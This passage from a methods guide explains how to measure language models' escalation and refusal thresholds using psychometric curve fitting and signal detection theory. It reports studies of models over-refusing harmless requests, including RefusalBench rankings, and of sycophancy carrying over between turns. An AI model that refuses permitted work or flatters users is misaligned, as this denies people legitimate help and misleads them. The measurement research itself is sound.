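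One unexpected non-escalation can flatten the fitted curve because the fit uses the logarithm of the likelihood. If the curve predicts 99.99% escalation at some level, one non-escalation there adds ln(0.0001), or about −9, to log L. With l fixed at zero, only a shallower curve avoids that penalty. If the tester of the invented assistant adds 20 trials at 100,000 dollars and the assistant fails to escalate once, the fitted spread rises from 0.315 to about 0.376, while the threshold rises only to about 1,060 dollars.

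Wichmann and Hill then simulated 672,000 data sets with lapse rates from 0 to 5%. Fixing the lapse rate l at zero made the estimated slopes up to 30% too shallow. Adding trials narrowed the 95% interval around the wrong value, so the true value often fell outside it. Fixing l at a small number such as 2% worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of it. They recommended estimating l between limits of 0 and 6%.

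The 6% limit suits trained human observers but could be badly wrong for a language model. In the tests by Weidener and colleagues, GLM-5's ceiling error was about 27%, and a 6% cap for such a model would bring back most of the bias. The tester should choose the cap after looking at the escalation rate for the most serious cases.

The opposite mistake is to fit l as a free parameter without testing at levels where it has a clear effect. Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* simulates 3,000 trials at five levels, over which the true curve rises only from about 27% to 73%. The resulting estimate of the lapse rate was hardly more certain than the assumption that went into it. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 7% and 10% fitted about equally well and differed mainly outside the tested range. The estimated midpoint was about −0.3, although the true midpoint was 0.

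The remedy is to run some trials at a very high severity, where nearly every non-escalation must be a ceiling error. Escalation tests also need trials at a very low severity to estimate the floor rate. If the tester runs several versions of the same test, fitting one shared l to all of them makes the estimate steadier, provided the true rate is the same in each.

Programs also differ in what they call the threshold. Wichmann and Hill use the midpoint a, because they want to know about the observer's eyesight and treat lapses as a nuisance. A supervisor cares about what the assistant actually does, lapses included. The severity at which P(x) reaches 50% is

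x = a + b × ln((0.5 − g) / (0.5 − l))

With a = 3, b = 0.3, no floor rate and a ceiling error l of 0.27, the invented assistant would reach 50% escalation at about 1,710 dollars, although the curve's midpoint is still 1,000 dollars. If l is 0.5 or more, the curve never crosses 50%.

### Bootstrap intervals

The standard-error formula assumes a large sample, and 20 trials per level may not be enough. The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation:

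1. Fit the curve to the real data.
2. At each level, simulate as many trials as the real test had, using the escalation probability from the fitted curve.
3. Fit a new curve to the simulated counts in exactly the same way, and record its threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Sort the recorded thresholds and take the middle 95% as the interval.

This is the parametric bootstrap. The nonparametric bootstrap instead draws at random from the real responses at each level. This is a weakness with escalation data, because a level with 0 escalations in 20 trials will also have 0 in every simulated set, as if the true rate were known to be zero.

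Wichmann and Hill prefer the parametric version, which assumes that thresholds scatter around the fitted curve much as they would around the true one. Because this assumption may not hold, they repeat the simulation from eight nearby combinations of the parameters and keep the widest interval. They also use an adjustment called BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated"), which allows for lopsided results.

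In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, the placement of the levels had a large effect on the intervals. In one comparison, they moved one of six levels from 75% correct to 95% correct, and the intervals became narrower for every threshold and slope they tested. Without a level that high, the intervals for the threshold were unstable in small tests. They therefore advise against placing all or most trials at 50%, even though trials there are individually the most informative about the threshold. Their observers chose between two options, which makes results near the bottom of the curve especially noisy, so high levels may help less for escalation. The invented assistant's sweep has levels at both ends, so it should avoid unstable intervals.

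### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian fit updates the probabilities of parameter values as QUEST and the psi method do, but with all the data at once. The starting probabilities are called the prior, and the updated ones the posterior. A program draws thousands of parameter combinations from the posterior, and the middle 95% of their thresholds gives the 95% interval.

For the office assistant, a reasonable prior for the threshold might be a normal distribution on the log scale with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts about 95% of the probability between 11 and 91,000 dollars. The prior for the spread must exclude negative values. In *Fitting the psychometric function*, Treutwein and Strasburger suggest a beta distribution for floor and ceiling errors because it stays between 0 and 1 and can favor small values. They respond to the common complaint that priors are subjective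 by noting that fixing l at zero is itself an extreme prior.

Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, compared bootstrap and Bayesian intervals on simulated data. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of six conditions, with 90 to 900 trials and lapse rates of 5% or 15%. A 90% interval should contain the true threshold 90% of the time. The bootstrap intervals, which used the BCa adjustment but apparently not the check on nearby parameters, contained it 71% to 86% of the time. The Bayesian intervals contained it 90% to 93% of the time. With 90 trials, this was partly because they were wider, but with 360 or 900 trials they were slightly narrower than the bootstrap intervals.

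Since Wichmann helped to develop both methods, this is fairly good evidence for the Bayesian one. But Kuss and colleagues gave both methods sensible limits on the lapse rate, and found both highly sensitive to those limits. Nobody yet knows what a sensible prior is for the lapse rate of a new language model. The tester should try a loose prior and a strict one. Either will do if the threshold hardly changes between them, but a large change means the test needs more trials at the top of the ladder.

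### Checking the fit

None of these intervals means much if the curve has the wrong shape. The usual measure of misfit is the deviance, which is twice the gap between log L for the fitted curve and log L for a model that matches every observed rate exactly:

D = 2 × sum over levels of [k × ln(k/(nP)) + (n − k) × ln((n − k)/(n(1 − P)))]

With five levels and two fitted parameters, a correct curve gives a deviance of about 3 on average and above 7.8 about 5% of the time. The counts at the start of this section give 0.21, which real data would almost never do. They fit so well only because they are invented. Wichmann and Hill note that a suspiciously good fit in a real study can mean someone removed inconvenient data.

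Suppose the assistant had escalated 1, 9, 4, 17 and 19 cases, with a dip at 1,000 dollars. The program would still report a threshold of exactly 1,000 dollars, with a spread of 0.42 and an ordinary-looking standard error. Only the deviance, at 13.8, would indicate a poor fit. If the curve were correct, a deviance that high would occur about three times in a thousand.

The cutoffs for deviance in statistical tables assume many trials at each level. Wichmann and Hill simulated data with only two trials at each of 60 levels, as an adaptive test might produce, and a test based on the tables wrongly rejected 31% of good fits, rising to 90% with 240 levels. They instead simulate 10,000 data sets from the fitted curve, as in the bootstrap, and compare the real deviance with the simulated deviances.

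They also recommend checking the misfit at each level, because the total can hide a pattern. In one of their experiments the deviance was unremarkable, but the curve was systematically too high in one part and too low in another, so they rejected it. Plotting the misfit against trial order can reveal drift, such as a change caused by a provider's update.

### Why slopes from staircases are too steep

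Slopes fitted to short staircases tend to be too steep, which makes a model look more decisive than it is. *Slope bias of psychometric functions derived from adaptive data* (Kaernbach, 2001) simulated staircases of 10 to 100 trials and found considerable bias in slopes fitted by maximum likelihood. *On measuring psychometric functions* (Dai, 1995) found that slopes were systematically too steep in tests of up to 120 trials, particularly with small steps. Constant stimuli gave less bias.

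This happens because each response determines whether the staircase collects more data at that level. Suppose a staircase for the invented assistant, with a step of 0.5, comes down to 316 dollars, where the true escalation rate is 16%. If the assistant doesn't escalate, severity goes back up and the record for this visit is 0 out of 1. If it does escalate, severity falls to 100 dollars and soon returns to 316, where the assistant gets another trial that will probably bring the record to 1 out of 2. Averaged over many visits, the observed rate is about 8% instead of 16%. For the same reason, the observed rate at 3,162 dollars averages about 92% instead of 84%. The two errors roughly cancel at the threshold, but both make the curve look steeper.

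The two invented staircases run earlier are an extreme case. Their 24 trials include no escalations below 1,000 dollars, escalations in 5 of the 9 trials at 1,000, and an escalation in every trial above that. The best-fitting spread is zero, although the true spread is 0.3.

The bias shrinks as each fit includes more data, so combining the trials from many staircases and fitting one curve is better than fitting each staircase separately and averaging the slopes. Adding some trials at fixed levels near the 10% and 90% points of the curve is better still. A tester who has run only one short staircase should report the threshold but not the spread.

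### When no ordinary curve fits

The data are perfectly separated if a model never escalates at 316 dollars or below and always does at 1,000 or above. Any midpoint between those amounts then fits perfectly as the spread approaches zero. The fitting program may fail to converge, or it may return a tiny spread with an enormous standard error. Given the sudden jumps that Dong and colleagues found, perfect separation could be common with language models. The threshold should be reported as an interval, between 316 and 1,000 dollars. The data also limit the spread, because with 20 independent trials at each level, a spread above 0.1 would produce this split less than 5% of the time.

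Suppose the assistant escalates 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 cases at the five levels, out of 20 at each, so its escalation rate never reaches 50%. The logistic fit puts the threshold at about $51,000, five times the largest amount tested. As with Reblitz-Richardson's refusal ladder, the result to report is the 25% escalation rate at the top level, with no threshold found in the tested range.

If escalations drop at the highest severities, a program that leaves l free will treat the drop as ceiling error and fit a curve that levels off. Capping l prevents this, and the poor fit then shows up in the deviance. Adding an x² term lets the curve fall again and gives two 50% points, one as it rises and one as it falls. Both matter to an operator, since cases above the second may get no human attention. As with any dip, the tester should confirm the drop with fresh trials before fitting this more flexible curve.

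**Three responses at once.** Escalations or referrals may also fall because another response replaces them. Suppose a different version of the invented assistant does exactly one of three things with each case. It answers, refers the user to an accountant, or refuses to continue. An ordered model treats these as steps along one scale, with two midpoints and a shared spread:

P(refer or refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − a₁)/b))

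P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − a₂)/b))

The probability of a referral is the first minus the second. With a₁ = 3, a₂ = 4 and b = 0.3, the results are:

| Missing money | Answer | Refer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| $3,162 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| $10,000 | 3% | 47% | 50% |

The referral rate never exceeds 68% and crosses 50% twice, at about 1,120 and 8,950 dollars. A single rising curve fitted to referrals alone could not capture the fall back below 50%. The ordered model gives two thresholds that are easier to interpret. From 1,000 dollars the assistant usually no longer just answers, and from 10,000 it usually refuses.

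The ordering is an assumption. A model might refuse because of an alarming word at any severity, and then refusal isn't a stronger form of referral. A multinomial model drops the ordering. It gives each response j a score of uⱼ + vⱼx, with the score for answering fixed at zero, and sets

P(j) = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all three responses

The unordered model needs somewhat more data than the ordered model because it has four parameters rather than three. Both models require exactly one label per reply. If a reply can both refuse and refer, the tester should fit separate curves for refusal and referral.

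## Separating a cautious model from one that cannot tell cases apart

A fitted threshold shows the point at which a model escalates half the time, but not why its behavior changes there. Suppose one office assistant has a threshold of 316 dollars and another has one of 560. The first may be more willing to report anything, or it may be worse at telling small losses from large ones.

Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) mention experiments that found higher thresholds for swear words than for neutral words. The mind may shield itself from unpleasant words, or people may want to be surer of what they saw before they report a swear word to an experimenter. Researchers can separate these explanations with signal detection theory, which also uses responses to cases where the right answer is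 no.

### Discriminability and criterion

The theory assumes that every case produces some amount of evidence that it is serious, and that the model responds when the evidence passes a cutoff. Serious cases produce more evidence on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. The tester sorts the cases into those that call for the response and those that don't, then measures two rates:

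- **H**, the hit rate, is the share of cases calling for the response that get it.
- **F**, the false-alarm rate, is the share of the other cases that get it anyway.

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The two measures are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

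c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Discriminability, d', is the distance between the average evidence from the two groups, in standard deviations. It is zero if the model responds equally often to both. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is negative if the model tends to give the response and positive if it tends not to.

Here are two invented models:

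| | Refuses harmful requests (H) | Refuses harmless requests (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Model B | 98% | 30% | 2.58 | −0.76 |

For Model A, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d' is 2.56 and c is 0. The models distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost equally well, but B is far more cautious. If B's cutoff moved to the midpoint, B would refuse about 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, as A does.

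Simpler scores don't show this. On an even mix of requests, A is right 90% of the time and B 84%, which makes B look worse at the task. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the hit rate, the share of correct answers, and the difference H − F all mix discriminability with readiness to respond.

### How both affect the threshold

So does a threshold. Take one low and one high level on a severity ladder, and suppose that z of the escalation rate rises in a straight line between them, as it does under a cumulative normal curve. Then

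threshold = midpoint of the two levels + (distance between them) × c/d'

For 100 and 10,000 dollars, the midpoint is x = 3 and the distance is 2. The two assistants at the start of this section both have c = −0.5:

| | Escalates $100 | Escalates $10,000 | d' | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 31% | 93% | 2 | $316 |
| Second assistant | 7% | 99% | 4 | $560 |

By this measure they are equally ready to escalate. The first has a lower threshold only because it is worse at telling the two amounts apart. Dong and colleagues found the same relationship in their tool-use test, where the point at which a model's fitted curve crossed one half correlated almost perfectly with c/d' (r = 0.999).

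The spread of the fitted curve gives much of the same information as d'. But d' also works on scales without units, such as the four-level clinical scale, and accounts for floor and ceiling errors.

### System prompts mostly move the criterion

An operator who wants more escalations will usually start by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any case. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how such edits affect refusals. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, including some that favor direct answers, refusals or clarifying questions. Each family had three levels of detail, and each level had three wordings. Ten open models responded to the same 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe, under every prompt. Three proprietary models responded to only 28 to 30 requests because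 of the cost.

The prompt family accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the variation in d'. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the direct-answer prompts. For a model with a d' of 2.4, moving from the average c under the direct-answer prompts (0.55) to the average under the refusal prompts (0.30) would raise refusals from 74% to 82% of unsafe requests, and from 4% to 7% of safe ones.

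More detailed prompts had a similar effect:

| Prompt | c | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.51 | 2.36 |
| Explicit conditions | 0.44 | 2.35 |
| Explicit conditions and a fallback | 0.36 | 2.41 |

Discriminability depended much more on the choice of model. Among the ten fully tested models, d' ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. An operator whose assistant confuses trivial and serious cases may therefore need a different model rather than a stricter prompt.

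These figures measure refusals rather than a model's ability to recognize harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, so harmless advice in reply to a dangerous request counted as a miss. The labels are also noisy, since a human rater agreed with the judge model on only 69% of 105 replies.

### A blank image can move either one

Even an input with no content can change how readily a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* tested 17 open models that accept both images and text, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Each model received 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, first as text alone and then with a plain white picture attached. The picture clearly shifted c in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser.

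| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40% → 74% | 90% → 97% | −0.73 | −0.34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 21% → 5% | 62% → 29% | +0.85 | +0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 4% | 48% → 24% | +0.29 | −0.75 |

LLaVA and Pixtral each lost about half of their refusals of harmful requests, so a test with only those requests would have made them look alike. But LLaVA became less likely to refuse harmless requests too, while its discriminability stayed the same. Pixtral refused harmless requests about as often as before, so it became worse at separating them from harmful ones.

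Pixtral was unusual. The shift in the criterion c was larger than the change in sensitivity d' in 16 of the 22 settings. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image. In 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a comparison, filler text of the same length did not reproduce the shift.

Nobody has run this experiment on escalations. Still, if an office assistant will read scanned invoices, the tester should attach a scan to every test case, because a threshold measured on text alone may not hold for scans.

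### RefusalBench and the ranking of models

Instead of refusal rates, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J to rank the models in RefusalBench, with its 141 prompts in 47 matched bundles. J is H − F, where H comes from the most dangerous version of each task and F from the harmless one. But J is one of the scores that Stanislaw and Todorov say mix discriminability with bias. Converting the published rates to d' and c changes the order again:

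| Model | Refuses harmless version | Refuses most dangerous version | J | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 82% | 0.79 | 2.8 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 3.3 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 88% | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 100% | 0.23 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.3 | −1.5 |

Because z(100%) is infinite, these values use the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of trials. The two Claude models' true d' could be much higher.

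Kimi has the lowest J and d'. Grok has the highest J. Opus 4.5 has a higher d' than Grok, but a lower J because it refuses so readily. A researcher who needs help with harmless proteins is still better served by Grok, because the errors a model actually makes matter more to them than how well it could do with a different cutoff.

Weidener and colleagues describe the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 as a regression in calibration. Refusals of harmless tasks more than doubled, while refusals of the most dangerous tasks were already at 100%. Those two rates can't show whether discriminability (d') fell. A model with Opus 4.5's d' that refused 77% of harmless tasks would refuse more than 99.9% of dangerous ones, which would look the same as 100% in 235 trials.

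Refusals had more room to rise in the middle tier, but they rose only from 92% to 96%, so d' between the harmless and middle versions fell from about 1.8 to 1.0. This suggests a real loss in the ability to tell the two apart, though the estimate is rough because nearly all the middle-tier tasks that Anthropic's models accepted involved writing analysis scripts. On Weidener and colleagues' online leaderboard, the later Opus 4.8 refuses 57% of harmless tasks, although a partly different panel of judge models scored it.

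### Decision bias in human thresholds

Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, measured how much such bias distorts estimates from the standard methods. They asked 74 people to detect faint gray circles on a checkerboard and analyzed the results of 69. They estimated each person's threshold in four ways, aiming for a contrast at which people would be right 70% of the time. They then tested each person on 100 further trials at each estimated threshold, half of them with no circles.

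| Method | Accuracy at the estimated threshold |
|---|---|
| Ordinary staircase | 84% |
| Ordinary constant stimuli | 85% |
| Constant stimuli with blank trials | 84% |
| Staircase with blank trials | 71% |

Tarasi and colleagues attribute overly high staircase thresholds to caution. Their participants tended to say "no" when unsure. An ordinary staircase treats each "no" as a failure to see the circles and raises the contrast.

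Their remedy is to run the staircase in blocks of ten trials, five with circles and five blank. After each block, the program averages the hit rate and the share of blank trials answered correctly. It lowers the contrast if the average is above 70% and raises it if the average is below. Adding blank trials to the method of constant stimuli didn't help, because the fitting program treated them as another point at the bottom of the curve.

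The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary staircase because it aims for 71% hits rather than 70% accuracy. Someone with 71% hits and 11% false alarms is right on (71 + 89) / 2 = 80% of an even mix of trials, so most of the gap between 70% and 84% comes from the different target. The new method is not entirely free of bias either. A person with a neutral criterion needs a d' of about 1.05 to reach 70% accuracy, while one as cautious as the average participant in the final test (c = 0.73) needs about 1.36.

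The new stepping rule would change little for the invented office assistant, which almost never escalates trivial cases. With five trivial cases in each block, accuracy would reach 70% at a loss of about 760 dollars, where the assistant escalates 40% of the other five cases. For an assistant with half the threshold, the staircase would settle at half that amount, so the result would still depend on how readily the assistant escalates. That is fine for a supervisor, who wants to know when the assistant will actually report a loss. The use of negative cases is the part worth copying.

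### Adding clear cases to every run

A tester can randomly mix clear negatives and clear positives into the ordinary staircase or sweep. For the invented assistant, these could be 20 cases at 10 dollars and 20 at 100,000. Responses to these cases don't affect the staircase's next level. They can be used to estimate the floor rate and the ceiling error, and would also show whether an assistant escalates everything.

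These cases are too easy to give a good estimate of d'. With 20 cases of each kind and the usual correction, even a perfect score gives a d' of only 3.96, so good models can't be told apart. Adding a second pair of levels that are closer together solves this. At 316 and 3,162 dollars, the invented assistant has a d' of 2.0. The standard error is about 0.5 with 20 trials at each level and about 0.2 with 100.

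The report should then give d' and c beside the threshold, and state the levels used to calculate them. Suppose an update halves the invented assistant's threshold to 500 dollars without changing its spread. Measured at 100 and 10,000 dollars, d' falls only from 3.64 to 3.58, while c falls from 0 to −0.44. The assistant has become more likely to escalate, and new instructions might reverse that. If the update instead doubles the spread to 0.6 and leaves the threshold at 1,000 dollars, d' drops to 2.0, a change that the threshold alone would not reveal.

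### Where the two measures can mislead

The separation between d' and c is exact only if the evidence is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups. Serious cases may well vary more than trivial ones. Suppose their standard deviation were 1.5 times as large, and the averages were 2.5 trivial-case standard deviations apart. Relaxing the cutoff until false alarms rose from 10% to 30% would then lower the calculated d' from 2.1 to 1.8, although only the cutoff had moved.

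The tester can't check this assumption with yes-or-no responses, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, but can check it with ratings. The tester could ask the model to rate from 1 to 6 how strongly each case calls for escalation, then calculate H and F for each possible cutoff. If the standard deviations are equal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. However, the model's ratings may not match what it does.

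*Represented but misread* (2026) tested the assumption in another way, by asking models whether texts were written by AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should change c but not d'. It changed c in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the other 24 the models gave nearly every text the same answer. The average change was 1.19 in c and 0.14 in d'. So the theory describes these models fairly well, but small differences in d' between prompts deserve little weight.

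The measured criterion also includes any preference for a particular answer. Dong and colleagues reversed their question so that "no" meant acting, and found that 4 of 16 models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they favored the word "no". A tester who asks "Should this go to a supervisor?" should also ask "Can you handle this alone?"

The most serious difficulty is deciding which cases should be escalated. The same invented assistant looks neutral, reluctant or overeager depending on the labels:

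| Should not be escalated | Should be escalated | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10,000 | 3.64 | 0 |
| $100 | $1,000 | 1.82 | +0.91 |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 1.82 | −0.91 |

When a decision involves money, an operator can settle the labels in advance by calculating what errors cost, as with the cost-based threshold for escalation. Labels are harder to settle for other subjects. RefusalBench assigns its tiers from official lists of pathogens and toxins, and even the requests in its most dangerous tier describe legitimate research, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse them. When Weidener and colleagues replaced that tier with their 15 plainly harmful requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.13 to 0.92, which moved it from eighth place to second. They say independent experts would have to decide which refusals in the middle tier were warranted.

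## Measuring order effects and hysteresis

The methods described so far run every trial in a fresh conversation, so earlier cases don't affect the threshold they measure. A tester can also run many cases in one continuing conversation, where the model's context contains the earlier cases and its replies to them. The threshold then depends on which cases came before and how the model handled them. The tester has to choose between these two designs first, and the choice should match how people will use the model.

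### Fresh or continuing conversations

Fresh conversations represent systems that open a new session for each case, such as a program that sends each expense claim to the model separately. Continuing conversations represent systems that keep earlier exchanges in the session, such as an office assistant working through a month's accounts or a chatbot talking to a user whose messages grow more desperate over an evening. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, adds agents that evaluate the consequences of their own earlier decisions and graders that score one item after another.

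Testing a model in one continuing session can give quite different results from testing it in fresh conversations. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put the same healthcare scenarios to 19 model configurations both ways. When the models had to choose between two patients, they left the choice to chance 83% of the time in a continuing session and 64% of the time in fresh conversations. The paper's main conclusions held in both formats, but a threshold is more sensitive to the format because it shifts whenever the response rate near it shifts.

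Telling a model to ignore earlier turns may not have the same effect as starting a fresh conversation. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested such instructions on seven open models and two sets of factual questions, 14 combinations in all. A simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, then asked the model to disregard the pressure. This request restored the model's normal behavior in only 2 of the 14 combinations, while deleting the earlier turns restored it in all 14. Deleting only some of them was not enough. In the five combinations with large effects, the full history raised the probability of the wrong answer by 0.46 even after the reset request, and keeping only the mildest turn still raised it by 0.28.

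A list of accounting cases probably has a less lasting effect on a model's later answers than repeated pressure does. A tester who wants fresh trials should still start a new conversation for each one, since this takes almost no extra effort.

### Requests that follow a refusal

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan measured how one refusal affects a model's next reply. The title refers to the finding that people are more likely to grant a small request after refusing a large one. Jordan wrote 60 small requests, each asking for an opinion on which institution of a given kind was worst in some respect, such as which advertising agency was most complacent about its problems. The large version of each request asked the model to rank every such institution, present the ranking as objectively correct, and insult anyone who disagreed.

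Nine models received each small request ten times under each of four conditions: on its own, after a harmless question on the same topic, after the large version, and after a large request on an unrelated topic. The models refused most of the large requests. The table shows how often five of the models then complied with the small request.

| Model | On its own | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After the related large request |
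|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

(The figures for unrelated requests come from a separate comparison, in which these models' rates for the small request on its own were within about two points of those shown.)

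A large request followed by a smaller one is a short falling series inside one conversation, so these results show how such a series would affect a refusal threshold. Opus 5 refused the smaller request less often than it would have in a fresh conversation, which would make its threshold look too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused it more often, which would make its threshold look too low. If the invented office assistant's escalation rate shifted as much as these compliance rates did, its threshold would rise about threefold with a shift like Opus 5's and fall nearly eightfold with one like Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Comparing the two models with falling series would therefore mostly measure how they react to their own refusals.

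The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models. Gemini's compliance fell as much after this question as after a refusal, so the drop may have little to do with refusing. The first and last columns alone would suggest that Gemini's refusal had carried over. They would also miss the effect on GPT-5 mini, whose values in those columns are close together even though a harmless question cut its compliance by three quarters.

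The direction of the order effect also depends on the kind of request. Jordan repeated the test on six models with refused requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for usable material such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger request, and the harmless question no longer reduced compliance. An order effect measured on requests for opinions therefore can't correct a threshold measured on cases of missing money.

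### Carry-over and similar questions

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured carry-over through whole conversations. They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. For refusals there are two states, and their measure adds two probabilities:

T = P(refuse | refused last time) + P(answer | answered last time)

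If a model's last response has no effect on its next one, the two probabilities add up to 1. For example, a model that refuses 70% of the time regardless of history has T = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. If a model always repeats its last response, T is 2.

They ran 100 conversations for each combination of three open models and six datasets, covering refusals, factual errors and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user suggests). Refusals had the highest values (1.57 and 1.59 on the two datasets), followed by sycophancy (1.33 and 1.14) and factual errors (1.13 and 1.12). The most recent turn mattered most, though turns two and three steps back still had some effect.

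However, part of this carry-over probably comes from the order of the questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other to imitate a coherent conversation. A model that refuses one question about weapons will tend to refuse the next one too, even with no memory of the first. If the invented assistant has no memory and goes through nine levels from 10 to 100,000 dollars in rising order, neighboring cases have similar severity, and this alone gives it a T of about 0.93 + 0.73 = 1.66, higher than any average in the study.

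When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, T for refusals fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They concluded that carry-over needs a consistent topic, but the drop would fit equally well if most of the original T came from similarity between the questions.

A fairer test on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its responses to the same question after a refusal and after an answer. In this test, the two probabilities added up to 1.17 and 1.05 for refusals, and to 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy. Some carry-over is real, but it looks much smaller, and refusal no longer stands out. The test used only questions that had received both kinds of response. Each refusal conversation also opened with an example refusal written by the researchers, which may have encouraged further refusals.

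To detect order effects in an escalation test, the tester has to compare responses to the same case after different histories. Runs of identical responses don't prove an order effect when severity changes steadily.

### After a user declines a referral

Crisis conversations are one of the clearest cases where a model's response should depend on what was said earlier. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity, then declined each referral to outside help, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

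Every opening exchange ended in a referral, nearly always in the chatbot's first reply. After that, Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less.

| Disclosure | Average refusals before referrals stopped | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject |
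|---|---|---|
| Passive wish to be dead | 3.01 | 40% |
| Active thoughts of suicide | 3.30 | 53% |
| Intent to act | 4.27 | 68% |

The study can't locate a referral threshold because even its mildest disclosure was far above it. Finding the threshold would require milder messages, perhaps starting with ordinary sadness after a bad week.

It does show how long referrals continue after the message that prompted them. A remark about cold castles would be unlikely to lead to a crisis referral in a new conversation, yet more than half of the conversations included at least one after the change of subject. The two measures also gave different results. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal but made a new referral later in 76% of its conversations, so "persistence" covers at least two behaviors.

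The count of refusals also has the same weakness as the method of limits, because a single reply without a referral ends the count. A chatbot that included a referral in 90% of its replies, whatever the user said, would average only 5.9 refusals out of ten. It would be better to send all ten refusals every time and record the referral rate after each.

### A protocol for hysteresis

Continuing regardless is also a sound way to measure hysteresis, the difference between the threshold found while severity rises and the one found while it falls.

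1. Measure the threshold in fresh conversations, using the levels planned for the sweeps.
2. Write several cases for each level and set each one at a different company. Fix the supervisor's answer to every report in advance, such as "Thanks, noted."
3. Run a rising sweep in one conversation, from the lowest level to the highest, without stopping when the model first escalates.
4. Run equal numbers of rising and falling sweeps, each in a new conversation, and pick the direction at random each time.
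5. Fit one curve to the rising sweeps and another to the falling ones.
6. Subtract the falling 50% point from the rising one, and report the difference with a 95% interval.

Running every sweep to the end avoids the stopping bias of the method of limits. That bias works in the opposite direction from persistence, so it could hide persistence. Even two interleaved staircases are a poor substitute for full sweeps, because a staircase mixes rising and falling steps in a single conversation.

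Some human experiments avoid complete sweeps in which the participant responds at every level. *The stabilization of visibility for sequentially presented, low-contrast objects* explains that people take a variable time to decide and respond, so it is uncertain which level caused the change. A model replies to each case separately, so it doesn't have this problem.

A positive difference indicates habituation, meaning that the model tends to repeat its last response. *Hysteresis as an Implicit Prior in Tactile Spatial Decision Making* describes this as the usual pattern in human perception, but the difference can also be negative in people. In *Effects of postural threat on perceptions of lower leg somatosensory stimuli*, standing volunteers noticed ankle rotations of 0.079 degrees when the rotations were growing and 0.105 degrees when they were shrinking. Given Jordan's results, a tester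 should be ready for a difference of either sign.

### A worked example

Suppose a new version of the invented assistant is influenced by its last response. In a fresh conversation its threshold is still 1,000 dollars. After a case it didn't escalate, the midpoint of its curve rises to x = 3.5, or about 3,160 dollars. After an escalation it drops to x = 2.6, or about 400 dollars. The spread stays at 0.3. Sweeps over nine levels from 10 to 100,000 dollars would on average give these escalation rates at the middle five:

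| Missing money | Fresh conversation | Rising sweep | Falling sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| $316 | 16% | 4% | 32% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 18% | 76% |
| $3,162 | 84% | 58% | 95% |
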